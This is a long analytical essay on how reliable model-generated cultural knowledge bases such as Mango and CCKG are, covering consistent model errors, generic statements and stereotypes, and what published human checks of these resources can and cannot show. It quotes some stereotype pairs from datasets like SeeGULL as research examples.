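Mango ranks entries by frequency, taking repetition as a sign of significance. Repetition is good evidence when it comes from independent witnesses, because they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. If five people in Tokyo who had never met each had a 10% chance of giving a visitor the same false advice about tipping, the chance that all five would give it would be 1 in 100,000.

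Five outputs from one model come from the same weights and the same training text. If the model produces a false statement nine times out of ten, all five outputs will contain it 59% of the time, and the same is true of a correct statement it produces equally often. The number of outputs that contain a statement then indicates how likely the model is to produce it, not whether it is true.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied this problem with trivia and science questions. For each question, they generated 15 answers with some randomness, added the model's single most likely answer, and looked for cases where all 16 had the same meaning and were wrong. Errors that varied between runs were much rarer in larger models, but errors that stayed the same were not, and in some cases were slightly more common.

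They also tested a method that treats disagreement between a model's answers as a sign of error. They scored it by how reliably it ranks a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on errors that stayed the same. The low scores are almost guaranteed by definition, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer never disagrees with itself. More importantly, they found that using bigger models does not eliminate the problem.

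Requiring a minimum count can still help to remove accidents. It would exclude "garuda puspa" if the term appeared in only one output out of a hundred. But it would also exclude real customs that the model rarely mentions. In OLMo-7B's answers about dinner, ranking by frequency would put chicken and rice far above most of the dishes that distinguish one cuisine from another.

Checking an answer with a second model works better than running the first model again. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. The overlap may be larger for customs than for science and trivia, because models from different companies learn from much of the same web text. If thousands of pages repeat a false belief about a country, two models can agree on it.

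## How does a statement about a culture become a stereotype?

An entry about a real custom can still mislead if a reader or a program applies it to people who do not follow that custom. In one of the test conversations that Nguyen and colleagues published, Ali, a visitor from Tunisia, plans his birthday in Tokyo with his new friend Hiroshi. Without a Mango entry in the prompt, GPT-3.5 had Hiroshi suggest drinks and the nightlife of Shibuya. When the researchers added an entry describing birthdays in Japan as occasions for "symbolic rituals", special meals and traditional ceremonies, GPT-3.5 had Hiroshi propose a prayer at a shrine and a fortune-telling ritual before the nightlife. All three human judges preferred the second reply overall, and two also found it more culturally sensitive. The judges were not asked how many people in Japan spend an adult's birthday that way.

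### Sentences that leave out "how many"

The birthday entry is a generic, a sentence that makes a general claim about a group without a word such as "all", "most" or "some". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* notes that "most ravens are black" answers the question of how many ravens are black, but "ravens are black" does not. A generic can also be true despite exceptions. A white raven does not refute "ravens are black", though a single dog that was not a mammal would refute "dogs are mammals". The two sentences have the same grammar, so a reader has to know something about ravens and dogs to tell how many exceptions the speaker would allow. Readers often lack that knowledge about a custom in an unfamiliar country.

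Philosophers have tried to translate generics into ordinary statements of quantity. *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* (2025) discusses the proposal that a generic is about all normal members of a group. This proposal is hard to reconcile with "birds lay eggs", which most people accept even though male birds are normal and lay no eggs.

Statements about customs often generalise over both people and occasions. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such statements "doubly generic". For example, "People in Japan do not tip" could mean that most people there never tip, or that most people there tip, but rarely.

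In 2022, Ryu and colleagues measured what makes people accept a generic. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, reanalysed their data and put the same sentences to language models. The human participants rated two factors. Prevalence is how likely a member of the group is to have the property, for example how likely a duck is to lay eggs. Cue validity is the reverse: if a bird lays eggs, how likely is it to be a duck? For sentences that attribute a property to a group, this formula fitted the ratings:

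A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

Here A is acceptability and C is cue validity, both on scales from −3 to 3, and P is prevalence from 0 to 100. Suppose the same rule holds for customs. A sentence about a distinctive custom that 20% of people follow (P = 20, C = 2) would score about 0.9, and one about an undistinctive custom that 90% follow (P = 90, C = −2) would score about 1.3. People would mildly accept both sentences, so acceptance is a poor guide to which custom is common. A sentence about an undistinctive custom that 20% follow would score −2.9, close to outright rejection. This is also why people accept "lions have manes" and reject "lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes.

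Readers can then infer more from the sentence than the evidence supports. Abassy and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Leslie and colleagues in which people accepted even "all ducks lay eggs", although male ducks don't lay eggs. If people interpret statements about customs the same way, a sentence can mention a practice because it is distinctive, and readers can take it as a claim about everyone in the culture.

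People may need even fewer examples to generalise about a group when the trait is dangerous. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (2026) sets out the striking property hypothesis, which holds that people generalise readily about harmful traits because failing to avoid a threat does more harm than avoiding a harmless stranger. This would help explain why people can make claims about a whole nationality on the basis of a few crimes. But the effect may be modest. In three preregistered experiments reported in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) found that dangerous properties made generics easier to assert, but they suspect that earlier work overestimated by how much.

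The twelve language models that Abassy and colleagues tested judged generics much as people do, weighing prevalence against cue validity, though less clearly. Most of the larger ones rejected "Canadians are right-handed", which is true of most Canadians but doesn't distinguish them from other people. Theories of human judgment give extra weight to striking properties, but the models did not. Their judgments depended most on whether they considered the sentence factually true. The models were judging finished sentences, so these results are only indirect evidence of what a model writes when asked to describe customs. However, the models were certainly trained on many sentences of this type. In *MGen* (2025), a collection of 3 million generics from naturally occurring text, the most common noun is "people".

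### One entry with the details put back

The table adds four details to the birthday entry, one at a time. The details are made up.

| Detail added | Resulting claim |
|---|---|
| None | People in Japan celebrate birthdays with symbolic rituals |
| Who | Parents in Japan celebrate their children's birthdays with symbolic rituals |
| Where | Parents in two rural prefectures of Japan celebrate their children's birthdays with symbolic rituals |
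| How often | About a third of parents in two rural prefectures of Japan do so |
| When | About a third of parents in two rural prefectures of Japan do so, on the child's first birthday only |

If the last row were true, few people would call the first row a lie. But the last row would give Hiroshi no reason to take an adult tourist to a shrine in Tokyo. The last row is also much easier to check, because a survey could show that the share is a tenth rather than a third, while a defender of the first row can treat every family that skips the ritual as an exception.

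### Where the details go missing

Mango's prompts steer the model towards differences between cultures. A proposal in *Generics and Alternatives* (2020) shows what such a search tends to find. It measures how assertable a generic is by a subtraction:

share of the group with the property − share of the alternative groups with it

If 95% of people in one country wear coats in winter, and so do 95% of people in the countries used for comparison, the difference is zero. If 30% of people in the country follow some wedding custom and 2% do elsewhere, the difference is 28 percentage points. A search for contrasts would therefore pick the wedding custom over the coats. The contrast would be real, but a statement that "people in X" follow the custom would be wrong for 70% of them.

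This argument is based on how the prompts work, and direct evidence for it is lacking. Nguyen and colleagues compared Mango with other knowledge bases, but not with a version of Mango made without contrasts. Crowd workers also rated Mango slightly better than Candle at avoiding stereotypes, so contrast prompts do not necessarily produce a worse collection than web extraction does.

The culture labels remove more detail. Mango's filter forbids words such as "some", "many", "few", "certain" and "parts of" in culture names. A careful writer would use these words to show that a custom belongs to part of a population. The filter would delete a statement labelled "some families in Japan" but keep the same statement labelled "Japan".

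CCKG labels cultures only by country, although Tonga and colleagues hope to use finer groups. All of Indonesia has one label, while IndoCulture, the test from which they adapted their topics, distinguishes eleven provinces.

Mango's summary sentences can also drop qualifiers that the first steps preserved. Two of the four statements in the tipping cluster are about restaurants or service staff, and one of these explains that a tip implies the price does not already include service. The summary mentions neither the setting nor the explanation, so a reader could apply it to a hotel porter or a tour guide. It does keep one qualifier, that tipping "can be" considered rude. A summary of similar statements tends to keep what they share, so it often loses settings and exceptions that only some of them mention.

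### Does "might" solve the problem?

Tonga and colleagues partly defend their entries by observing that GPT-4o often used words such as "might" and "will likely" to describe how people react, which suggests that the entries are less absolute than critics fear.

There is some evidence that hedges help. *Generics in science communication* (2026) tested how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret study conclusions. Overall, they judged generics more generalizable than claims in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". Readers of cultural entries may well make the same distinction, although a scientific conclusion differs from a claim about a nation.

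"Might" is a weaker hedge than "will likely". "People looking for breakfast in Indonesia might want soto ayam" is true if a few people want it, and the same could be said of many other dishes. "Will likely" implies a probability above one half, so it makes a stronger claim than an unhedged generic statement, which people may accept when it holds for 20% of a group. Neither hedge specifies which people want the soup, or where.

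The hedges also may not show how widespread a custom is. CCKG's prompts define two of the relations with the word "likely", as in what the person "would likely want to do" next, so the model may simply have repeated the wording of its instructions. Hedges are easy to lose, too. The researchers' own example of the "want to do" relation, "If x buys groceries, x will want to cook", omits "likely", and the triple behind such a sentence has no field for a probability.

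Hedges also weaken when a program joins entries into a path. The Indonesian breakfast path has four links. Suppose each link is likely, with 70% of the people who reach one step going on to the next. Then only about 24% of people (0.7⁴) complete the path, even though most people continue at each step.

Researchers who study stereotypes generally accept that a hedged sentence can still be a stereotype. Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, look for three signs of generalizing language: a name for a group, a grammatical form that generalizes, and a lasting trait attributed to the whole group. These forms include sentences with an adverb of quantity. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise gives its model a sentence about young women being "usually too emotional" to make decisions as an example of a generic.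 Although "usually" allows for exceptions, the sentence still leaves each young woman to prove that she is not too emotional.

### Three questions behind one label

Annotators who mark an entry as a stereotype may be judging whether many people believe it, whether it is true of most members of the group, or whether repeating it does harm. These judgments can differ. For example, "Canadians are right-handed" is true of most Canadians but is hardly a popular belief about them. The idea that Nepalese people are mountaineers is popular in some places and obviously false of most Nepalese people, but it offends few people.

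An entry can also be based on an accurate statistic and still be a stereotype. *SeeGULL* (Jha, Davani and colleagues, 2023) notes that text associates women with both breast cancer and nursing, but only the second association is a common stereotype. Most nurses are women, so being a nurse is strong evidence of being a woman (high cue validity). The stereotype appears when someone wrongly takes this to mean that most women are nurses (high prevalence). Even a custom that 80% of a country's people follow becomes a stereotype, as this field uses the term, when a program assumes that a particular person follows it without allowing for the other 20%.

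Whether a statement about a culture is harmful depends on its context as well as its content. Jha and colleagues give the example of "Asians are hardworking", which sounds like praise but becomes a problem when someone uses it to rank Asians against other groups. It also often accompanies the belief that Asians are socially awkward.

Some checks combine these questions. Mango's stereotype-avoidance score, for instance, covers both stereotypes and offensive material, so a low rating leaves a developer unsure how to fix a statement. A false statement should be removed, while a true but overgeneral one may only need the word "some" or a specified age group.

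### SeeGULL: stereotypes on purpose

Jha and colleagues separated two of the three questions when they built SeeGULL, a collection of stereotypes for testing language models. They used models to write the candidates because people writing lists by hand can include only what they know. Each prompt contained two known stereotypes, each written as a pair, such as "German, practical" and "British, domineering", and three models (PaLM, GPT-3 and T0) continued the list. This method is similar to Mango's.

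The models produced 80,977 different candidates for nationalities and for US and Indian states. For nationalities, the researchers selected about 1,000 candidates from each of eight world regions for checking. They ranked candidates by a salience score, which is high when the models often link a word to one country and rarely to others. The score therefore favours whatever sets a group apart, as Mango's contrasts do.

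Three annotators living in the region then judged each candidate. Their instructions stressed that they should judge whether such an opinion was common, regardless of their own beliefs. A "no" could therefore mean that the candidate was a fact ("Irish, Ireland"), nonsense ("Americans, trees") or an idea that nobody holds.

At least one annotator recognised a stereotype in 7,750 of the nationality pairs, and all three did in 1,171, about 15% of those 7,750. These counts can't be reliably converted into shares of all the pairs judged. The total of 80,977 includes the state-level candidates and many others that nobody judged. A total of 8,000, based on 1,000 candidates in each of eight regions, cannot be exact either, because the published counts for five regions account for 4,054 of the 7,750 pairs, which leaves 3,696 for the other three, an average of more than 1,000 each.

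These figures show that models can supply stereotypes about almost any nationality, and that people in the same region often disagree about which stereotypes exist. They do not show how many entries in an ordinary cultural knowledge base are stereotypes, because the prompts asked for stereotypes.

### Who recognises a stereotype

For every region except North America, Jha and colleagues recruited a second set of annotators, who identified with a group from the region but lived in North America. In each of these regions, at least 10% of the stereotypes were familiar only to this second set, and at least 10% to both. The table shows how many of the three annotators in each set recognised a pair. The last column gives the average offensiveness, rated separately from −1 (not offensive) to 4 (extremely offensive).

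| Pair | Living in the region | Living in North America | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gangsters | 3 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Greeks, proud | 3 | 3 | −1.0 |
| Nigerian, scammers | 2 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Japanese, greedy | 2 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Nepalese, mountaineers | 0 | 2 | −1.0 |
| Sri Lankan, good at cricket | 0 | 3 | −1.0 |

People hear different stereotypes about their own culture depending on where they live. A check that uses only emigrants, who are often easier for Western researchers to recruit, would miss many that neighbours at home hold about one another, and a check that uses only residents would miss many that foreigners hold about the country.

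However, "in the region" is much broader than "in the country". The annotators lived in 16 countries, which did not include Japan. Those for Japan's region lived in China, Indonesia and Vietnam, so the two who recognised the stereotype that Japanese people are greedy were describing how others see Japan. All three annotators for sub-Saharan Africa lived in Kenya, so they also judged the pairs about Nigerians.

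The offensiveness ratings have a similar limit. Raters judged each word as a description of an unspecified group, and the researchers gave the word the same score for every nationality. The scores cannot reflect that a word may hurt one people more than another because of their history.

*SeeGULL Multilingual* (Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues, 2024), the successor to *SeeGULL*, prompted Google's PaLM 2 in 20 languages and had three people in the relevant country judge each candidate stereotype. This gave 25,861 stereotypes from 23 countries. People who shared a language did not always recognise the same stereotypes. Annotators in Portugal and Brazil judged the same 1,138 pairs of a group and an attribute in Portuguese, and at least two of the three annotators recognised 45.4% of them as stereotypes in Portugal, compared with 74.6% in Brazil. For example, all three Brazilians recognised the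 pair describing Colombians as party-goers, but only one of the Portuguese did.

### Stereotypes collected from people

Other projects collect stereotypes from people instead of models. For *SAFARI*, Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026) worked with two African organisations to interview 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The interviewers spoke to participants by telephone in their preferred languages, partly because many standard keyboards lack the characters these languages need. They asked each person to give 10 to 15 stereotypes from their country and to rate separately how widespread and how offensive each one was. The interviews produced 3,534 stereotypes in English, and the researchers had most of them translated into 15 local languages.

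More than half of the stereotypes, 1,919, are about ethnic groups within the four countries. Participants described the Kikuyu in Kenya and the Igbo in Nigeria as fond of money, for example, and many Ghanaians named stereotypes about police officers, politicians and nurses. A knowledge base that labels everything "Kenya" or "Nigeria" cannot record these distinctions, and it could attach one ethnic group's prejudice about another to the whole country. *AfriStereo* (2025), which used an open survey in three African countries, also collected stereotypes by ethnic group, profession, age and religion.

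The *SAFARI* interviewers noticed that stereotypes often became less offensive in English translation. Someone who checks an English entry about a Kenyan community may therefore underestimate how offensive it would sound in Swahili or Kikuyu.

People may also protect their own group. For *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2025) collected 4,789 associations from 83 people in 15 countries. Participants rated how well known each association was in their region, from 1 to 5. When an association was about their own nationality, the average was 4.27 for positive traits and 3.51 for negative ones. For other nationalities, the averages were 3.53 and 3.43. Ivetta and colleagues suspect that people are reluctant to confirm unflattering ideas about themselves. Another possibility is that people hear fewer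 of these ideas at home, as the *SeeGULL* comparison would suggest. Either way, a native speaker may fail to flag a negative stereotype that an outsider would recognise.

### The CCKG audit

Tonga and colleagues ran a small check for stereotypes in CCKG, on entries about weddings and death. For each of Egypt, Indonesia, Japan and China, two native speakers read 30 entries in English and 30 in the national language. The check did not cover the graph for England. The judges answered yes, no or unsure when asked whether the text contained "overly generalized, stereotypical, or unfair assumptions" about individuals in the culture. The table gives the share of "yes" answers. The counts in brackets assume 60 judgments in each cell, which fits all the published percentages.

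| Country | Entries in English | Entries in the national language |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0% | 0% |
| Egypt | 0% | 3.3% (2) |
| Indonesia | 1.7% (1) | 5.0% (3) |
| Japan | 8.3% (5) | 20.0% (12) |

Overall, 23 of 480 answers were "yes", and 17 of those were about Japan. The researchers conclude that most entries were not stereotypical, and they recommend larger audits on more topics. The Japanese figure could reflect worse entries or stricter judges, since each country had its own pair of judges. The 20% figure is a share of answers, which can differ from the share of entries flagged. The two judges flagged 6 of the 30 entries if they always agreed, and 12 if they never flagged the same one. A sample of 30 entries is also small.

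The low numbers are hard to interpret because the question combines three different things. "Overly generalized" is about how many people follow a custom, "stereotypical" could be about what others believe, and "unfair" is about harm. A judge who considers a wedding custom common and harmless may well answer "no", even if the entry leaves out everyone who marries differently. The audit covered weddings and death, which are sensitive topics, but not punctuality, cleanliness or financial habits, which are also on CCKG's list of subtopics and are familiar subjects of national stereotypes.

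## How many entries are wrong, according to published checks?

Researchers have published several checks of cultural knowledge bases, but none reports how many entries describe customs that do not exist. The closest figures for model-written entries come from CCKG, where native speakers judged 3.4% to 29.3% of assertions incorrect, depending on the country and language. These include assertions that link two real actions incorrectly, so the share of invented customs could be much lower.

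The table compares these results with checks of collections taken from existing text. It includes two resources not yet described. For *CultureScope*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o extract statements about Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures from web pages. GPT-5.2 wrote the items for *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test about Southeast Asian cultures in which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

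| Resource | Where the text came from | Judges | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoKG, 2022 | Reddit and Twitter | 3 students | 100 entries | Coherent, complete and on topic? | 51.5% passed |
| Candle, 2022 | Web pages, with summaries by GPT-3 | 3 crowd workers per entry | 100 entries on 5 countries | Generally true? | Mean 1.50 out of 2 |
| Candle, 2022 | As above | 3 crowd workers per entry | 500 entries on 196 countries | Generally true? | Mean 1.25 out of 2 |
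| CultureAtlas, 2024 | Wikipedia, processed with a language model | 5 people | 10 per processing step | Correct statement about a culture? | 93.2% passed |
| CultureBank, 2024 | TikTok and Reddit, processed with Llama 2 and Mixtral | 4 people | 200 entries | Is related information online? | 93.3% (TikTok), 94.0% (Reddit) |
| Mango, 2024 | GPT-3.5, from memory | 3 crowd workers per entry | 300 entries | Plausible as cultural knowledge? | Mean 1.53 out of 2 |
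| CultureScope, 2025 | Web pages, extracted by GPT-4o | 2 people per culture | Apparently 140 per culture | Free of factual and wording errors? | 97.1% to 99.3% |
| CCKG, 2026 | GPT-4o, from memory | 2 native speakers per country | 220 to 451 assertions per graph | Valid actions, correctly linked? | 70.7% to 96.6% |
| SEA-NLI, 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 27 people from 8 countries | The test set | Is the label right? | 8.89% of labels changed |

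GPT-4o, released in 2024, appears to be the newest model to have written a knowledge base from memory that people then checked in this way. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but SEA-NLI is only indirect evidence about this, because it is a test set rather than a knowledge base.

### Similar percentages, different questions

StereoKG has the lowest pass rate in the table, but an entry could pass without being true. Deshpande and colleagues counted an entry as passing if it made sense, was grammatically complete, and expressed a stereotype or a piece of cultural knowledge. The judges also rated how much they believed each entry on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average was only 1.36. Entries based on several similar posts passed more often than entries based on one (59.2% against 44.0%), and the judges found them somewhat more believable.

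For CultureAtlas, Fung and colleagues told judges to fail sentences that were false, had unclear pronouns or were not specific to a culture. Only 49.5% of the original Wikipedia sentences passed. The pass rate rose to 93.2% after the researchers' program removed sentences about one-off events and added missing context, so most of the early failures were probably not due to false claims.

Ten sentences per step is also a very small sample for a collection that covers 193 countries. It is unclear how many judgments the 93.2% pass rate is based on, because five judges each giving a yes or no on the same ten sentences would produce a multiple of 2%. The judges also checked the norms that a model had invented as false answers, and 92.0% of those passed. With the other 8%, a model could be marked wrong for a correct answer.

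Shi and colleagues avoided fact-checking because CultureBank's entries are personal reports, often with nuances that are hard to verify. They instead checked for related information online. A myth that many websites repeat would pass this check, and an entry that garbles its source might also pass if a page on the same topic exists. Llama 2 garbled sources fairly often. When the researchers tested its extraction on 240 examples, it was accurate 82% of the time across the fields of an entry.

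The CultureScope figures are the best in the table. They are consistent with each annotator finding one to four faulty entries in a sample of 140 per culture. But the researchers mainly checked that entries matched their source web pages, and they assumed that the top Google results were accurate. The check is good evidence that GPT-4o can copy a custom from a page without distorting it. CCKG's lower scores came from the same model writing from memory, which suggests that a source page helps, although the two checks measured different things.

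In SEA-NLI, annotators changed 8.89% of the labels and flagged 1.48% of the items for quality problems. A wrong label means GPT-5.2 misjudged whether one sentence follows from another, which can happen even when both sentences describe real customs. The researchers concluded that GPT-5.2 can produce reliable candidates with suitable prompts but that people still need to check them.

Some projects publish agreement between annotators instead of a pass rate. For each of six countries in *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (2025), two students who had grown up there labelled model-written norms as representative of their culture or not. Each pair agreed at least 90% of the time. Agreement alone doesn't show how many norms passed, since two people who reject the same norm also agree. In some countries, however, the students accepted every norm.

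### What Mango's average can hide

Nguyen and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, check Mango and three other resources. The workers rated each entry 0 for no, 1 for unclear or 2 for yes on three criteria. One was cultural relevance, meaning that the entry was plausible and represented cultural knowledge. Mango averaged 1.53 on relevance, 1.61 on avoiding stereotypes and 1.79 on language. Candle averaged 1.42, 1.54 and 1.67, and all three differences were statistically significant.

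It is tempting to divide 1.53 by 2 and call Mango 76.5% accurate. But the same average can come from very different sets of ratings. If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of ratings at 0, 1 and 2, then:

p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1

p₁ + 2p₂ = 1.53

The average does not determine how many ratings were outright rejections, because there are three unknown shares and only two equations. The table shows the two extremes, with a real case from Candle between them.

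| Case | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible rejections | 0% | 47% | 53% | 1.53 |
| Candle's geography entries | 16% | 16% | 68% | 1.52 |
| Most possible rejections | 23.5% | 0% | 76.5% | 1.53 |

The middle row is an estimate based on part of Candle, for which Nguyen and colleagues published both the mean rating and the share of ratings above zero. If Mango's ratings were spread the same way, workers rejected its entries about 16% of the time. This is only a guess, but a reasonable one, because much the same team used the same marketplace and a similar three-point scale.

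Even if the rejection rate were known, it would not give the number of bad entries, because several workers rated each entry. Three workers rated each of the 300 entries from Mango, for a total of 900 ratings. At the upper limit of 23.5%, about 211 of those ratings were rejections. They could be spread over about 70 entries that all three workers rejected, or about 211 entries that only one worker rejected.

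The ratings also depend on what the annotators knew. In the Mango check, 41.8% of annotators reported being very familiar with the relevant cultures, 37.4% somewhat familiar and 20.8% not familiar. The researchers advised the last group to search the internet, but they paid $0.30 per batch of five entries and expected each batch to take a minute and a half. That leaves 18 seconds to rate each entry on three criteria and look anything up.

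Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that most workers on the marketplace come from the United States and India, and that familiarity does not guarantee good ratings. Such workers may know little about most countries. When workers in the Candle study rated whether they had heard of an entry before, entries on 196 countries averaged 0.89 out of 2, so at most 44.5% of the answers can have been a clear yes.

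A person who knows little about Bhutan can reject an absurd claim about it, but would have trouble rejecting the invented "Khyenkhor Robes" from CultureAtlas. Plausibility ratings from outsiders therefore probably make model-written entries look more accurate than they are. Outsiders may also doubt real customs that sound strange, which causes some error in the other direction.

Scores are also hard to compare between samples. Candle's entries averaged 1.50 for five large countries but 1.25 for 196 countries, and 1.42 in the later Mango study. StereoKG's average rose from 0.54 in the Candle study to 0.79 in the Mango study. Most of these shifts are larger than Mango's lead of 0.11 over Candle. But the workers rated Mango and Candle under the same conditions, so the lead is decent evidence that GPT-3.5's entries seemed more plausible to crowd workers than sentences from the web did. Entries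 from the older GPT-3 scored about the same as web text, at 1.26 against 1.25.

### CCKG: correct, specific and coherent

Tonga and colleagues used judges who knew the cultures much better. For each country, they recruited two native speakers who had lived there for at least ten years and whose parents were also natives. The judges answered yes or no to each question, so the results are percentages instead of averages on a scale.

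An assertion is correct if both actions are valid and the relation between them is accurate. It is relevant if it is specific to the country rather than universal or common to many cultures. Coherence again means only that the steps of a path follow logically. The paper does not report how many assertions are both correct and relevant, so the last column gives the possible range.

| Graph | Correct | Relevant | Coherent paths | Correct and relevant |
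|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, English | 96.6% | 40.0% | 82.9% | 36.6–40.0% |
| China, English | 86.9% | 80.8% | 70.2% | 67.7–80.8% |
| China, Chinese | 85.2% | 59.1% | 59.9% | 44.3–59.1% |
| Egypt, English | 89.2% | 56.9% | 96.1% | 46.1–56.9% |
| Egypt, Arabic | 82.8% | 13.4% | 89.9% | 0–13.4% |
| Japan, English | 88.3% | 72.7% | 42.9% | 61.0–72.7% |
| Japan, Japanese | 83.4% | 55.9% | 63.9% | 39.3–55.9% |
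| Indonesia, English | 81.0% | 40.0% | 72.2% | 21.0–40.0% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 70.7% | 42.1% | 73.9% | 12.8–42.1% |

The ranges reflect the unknown overlap between incorrect and irrelevant assertions. For China in English, the judges found 13.1% of assertions incorrect and 19.2% not relevant. If no assertion failed on both counts, 67.7% are both correct and relevant. If every incorrect assertion was also irrelevant, the share rises to 80.8%. For Egypt in Arabic, at most 13.4% of assertions were relevant, so the share that are both correct and relevant can't be higher than that. If the sample is representative, at most about 630 of that graph's 4,721 assertions are both correct and specific to Egypt.

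An entry can score low on relevance and still be true. "If someone gives a gift, they get thanked" is correct in Egypt, but also nearly everywhere else. At least 69.4% of the judgments on the Arabic graph (82.8% minus 13.4%) must have concerned correct but generic assertions like this one. Some of these may be central to Egyptian life. A religious custom that Egyptians share with many other Muslim countries could fail the relevance question because it is "broadly cross-cultural".

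England's graph had the highest correctness score of all nine but one of the lowest relevance scores. The low relevance is probably because many English habits are common in other countries too, not because GPT-4o lacked information about England.

Mango's "cultural relevance" measures whether an entry is plausible, so it is closer to CCKG's correctness than to CCKG's measure of the same name. CCKG's relevance is closest to the distinctiveness score in the Candle study, which measured whether an entry sets a group apart from others. Comparing Mango's 1.53 out of 2 with CCKG's 13.4% would wrongly suggest that GPT-3.5 was far better at generating cultural knowledge than its successor.

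Correctness is also an imperfect measure of truth. An assertion that people gather ingredients as an effect of cooking a meal would be incorrect, even though both actions are ordinary. The 29.3% of incorrect assertions in the Indonesian-language graph includes such mistakes as well as any customs that don't exist. Conversely, a judge might pass an assertion that guests at an invented ceremony bring gifts, if the link seems sensible and the judge assumes that the ceremony belongs to another region. The stereotype audit of CCKG didn't check whether the customs existed either.

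The judges rated a moderately large number of assertions, but these came from only 50 paths per graph. For the Indonesian-language graph of Indonesia, with 220 assertions, the margin of error from chance alone is about 6 percentage points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because assertions from the same path tend to be right or wrong together. The 1.7-point gap in correctness between China's two graphs is too small to mean much.

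### Why English scored higher

Tonga and colleagues conclude that models represent cultural knowledge best in English, even for countries where most people speak another language. For the four countries with graphs in both English and the national language, the English graph scored higher in nine of the twelve comparisons. Correctness averaged 86.4% in English and 80.5% in the national languages, and relevance averaged 62.6% and 42.6%.

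The paper's claim that coherence is higher in English depends on including England, which has only an English graph. Without England, coherence averages 70.4% in English and 71.9% in the national languages. The English paths are also longer, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of language.

The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o having learned from less text in the other languages. That could mean the model knows less about Egypt when it works in Arabic, or that it has the knowledge but writes worse Arabic.

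Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate the two with multiple-choice questions in 13 languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. They gave about 80 models two sets of questions, one about local culture and one that needs no local knowledge, each in English and in the local language. From the answers they estimated each model's ability, θ, and each question's difficulty, b, with a standard formula from educational testing:

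probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

They then subtracted one gap from another:

knowledge gap = (local-language ability − English ability on cultural questions) − (local-language ability − English ability on general questions)

The second bracket measures how much worse a model is at the local language than at English. It averaged −0.79, so a model with a 50% chance of answering a general question correctly in English had about a 31% chance in the local language. For Chinese, this gap was −0.44, but on questions about Chinese culture the models did 0.48 better in Chinese than in English. The knowledge gap was therefore 0.48 − (−0.44) = 0.92 in favour of Chinese. Across all languages, the knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of combinations of model and language, even though raw scores on cultural questions were often higher in English.

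If the same is true of writing down customs, which is harder than picking an answer, GPT-4o may have more knowledge of Egypt available in Arabic than its Arabic graph suggests, with weak Arabic hiding it. But the method may exaggerate the effect. The general questions came from an English test that people translated into the other languages, while the cultural questions were written in the local languages and a model translated them into English. If translation makes questions harder, it would lower the local-language scores on the general questions and the English scores on the cultural ones, and both would widen the knowledge gap. Native speakers checked the English translations of the cultural questions and the researchers kept only good ones, which should limit the problem.

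Another possibility is that the check itself favours English. All of CCKG's judges except the two for England were reading English as a second language. An Egyptian judge would notice a clumsy phrase in Arabic immediately but might miss its equivalent in English. Because judges could only answer yes or no, they may have marked a badly worded assertion as incorrect even if the custom is real. Studies of Sundanese and Igbo have found that language errors and false content vary separately, but CCKG's correctness score doesn't separate them.

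Local words could have a similar effect on relevance. "Warung" stands out in an English sentence as something Indonesian, but it is an everyday word in Indonesian. This would make English entries seem more specific than they are. However, Indonesia is the one country where relevance was slightly lower in English, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Some indirect evidence supports the idea that the check is biased. When Tonga and colleagues had people rate stories, the raters agreed less about English stories than about those in their own languages. The researchers suggest that expressions tied to traditions lose nuance in English. When they added CCKG assertions to the prompts of smaller models, the Arabic and Indonesian assertions, despite their lower ratings, helped more on average than the English ones.

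Researchers could settle much of this by translating the Arabic entries into English and the English ones into Arabic, then having Egyptian judges rate all four sets without knowing which were originals. If the Arabic entries scored higher in English translation, the judges would be responding to the language. If they still scored lower than the English ones, GPT-4o's knowledge would be the more likely cause. Until someone does this, the gap is poor evidence that a developer should build a knowledge base about Egypt in English.

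### True, false and unverifiable

The checks so far mostly rate each entry as pass or fail. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, added a third category, "unverifiable". They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. A second model, GPT-4.1 nano, then extracted up to ten claims from each sampled article and compared them with outside sources. It labelled a claim true if the sources supported it, false if they contradicted it, and unverifiable if they did neither.

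| Sample | Source of evidence | True | False | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 567 articles on subjects in Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| 311 articles on subjects not in Wikipedia | Selected websites | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

The error rate in the first row is between 1.2% and nearly 32%, depending on how one counts the unverifiable claims. Saeed and Razniewski think the problem is mainly missing evidence. As the model moved from its starting subject to more obscure ones, the share of true claims fell from 94.0% to 56.0%, while the share of false claims never rose above 2%. Most of the unverifiable claims may be true, but the same pattern would appear if the model invented details about obscure subjects that no website mentions.

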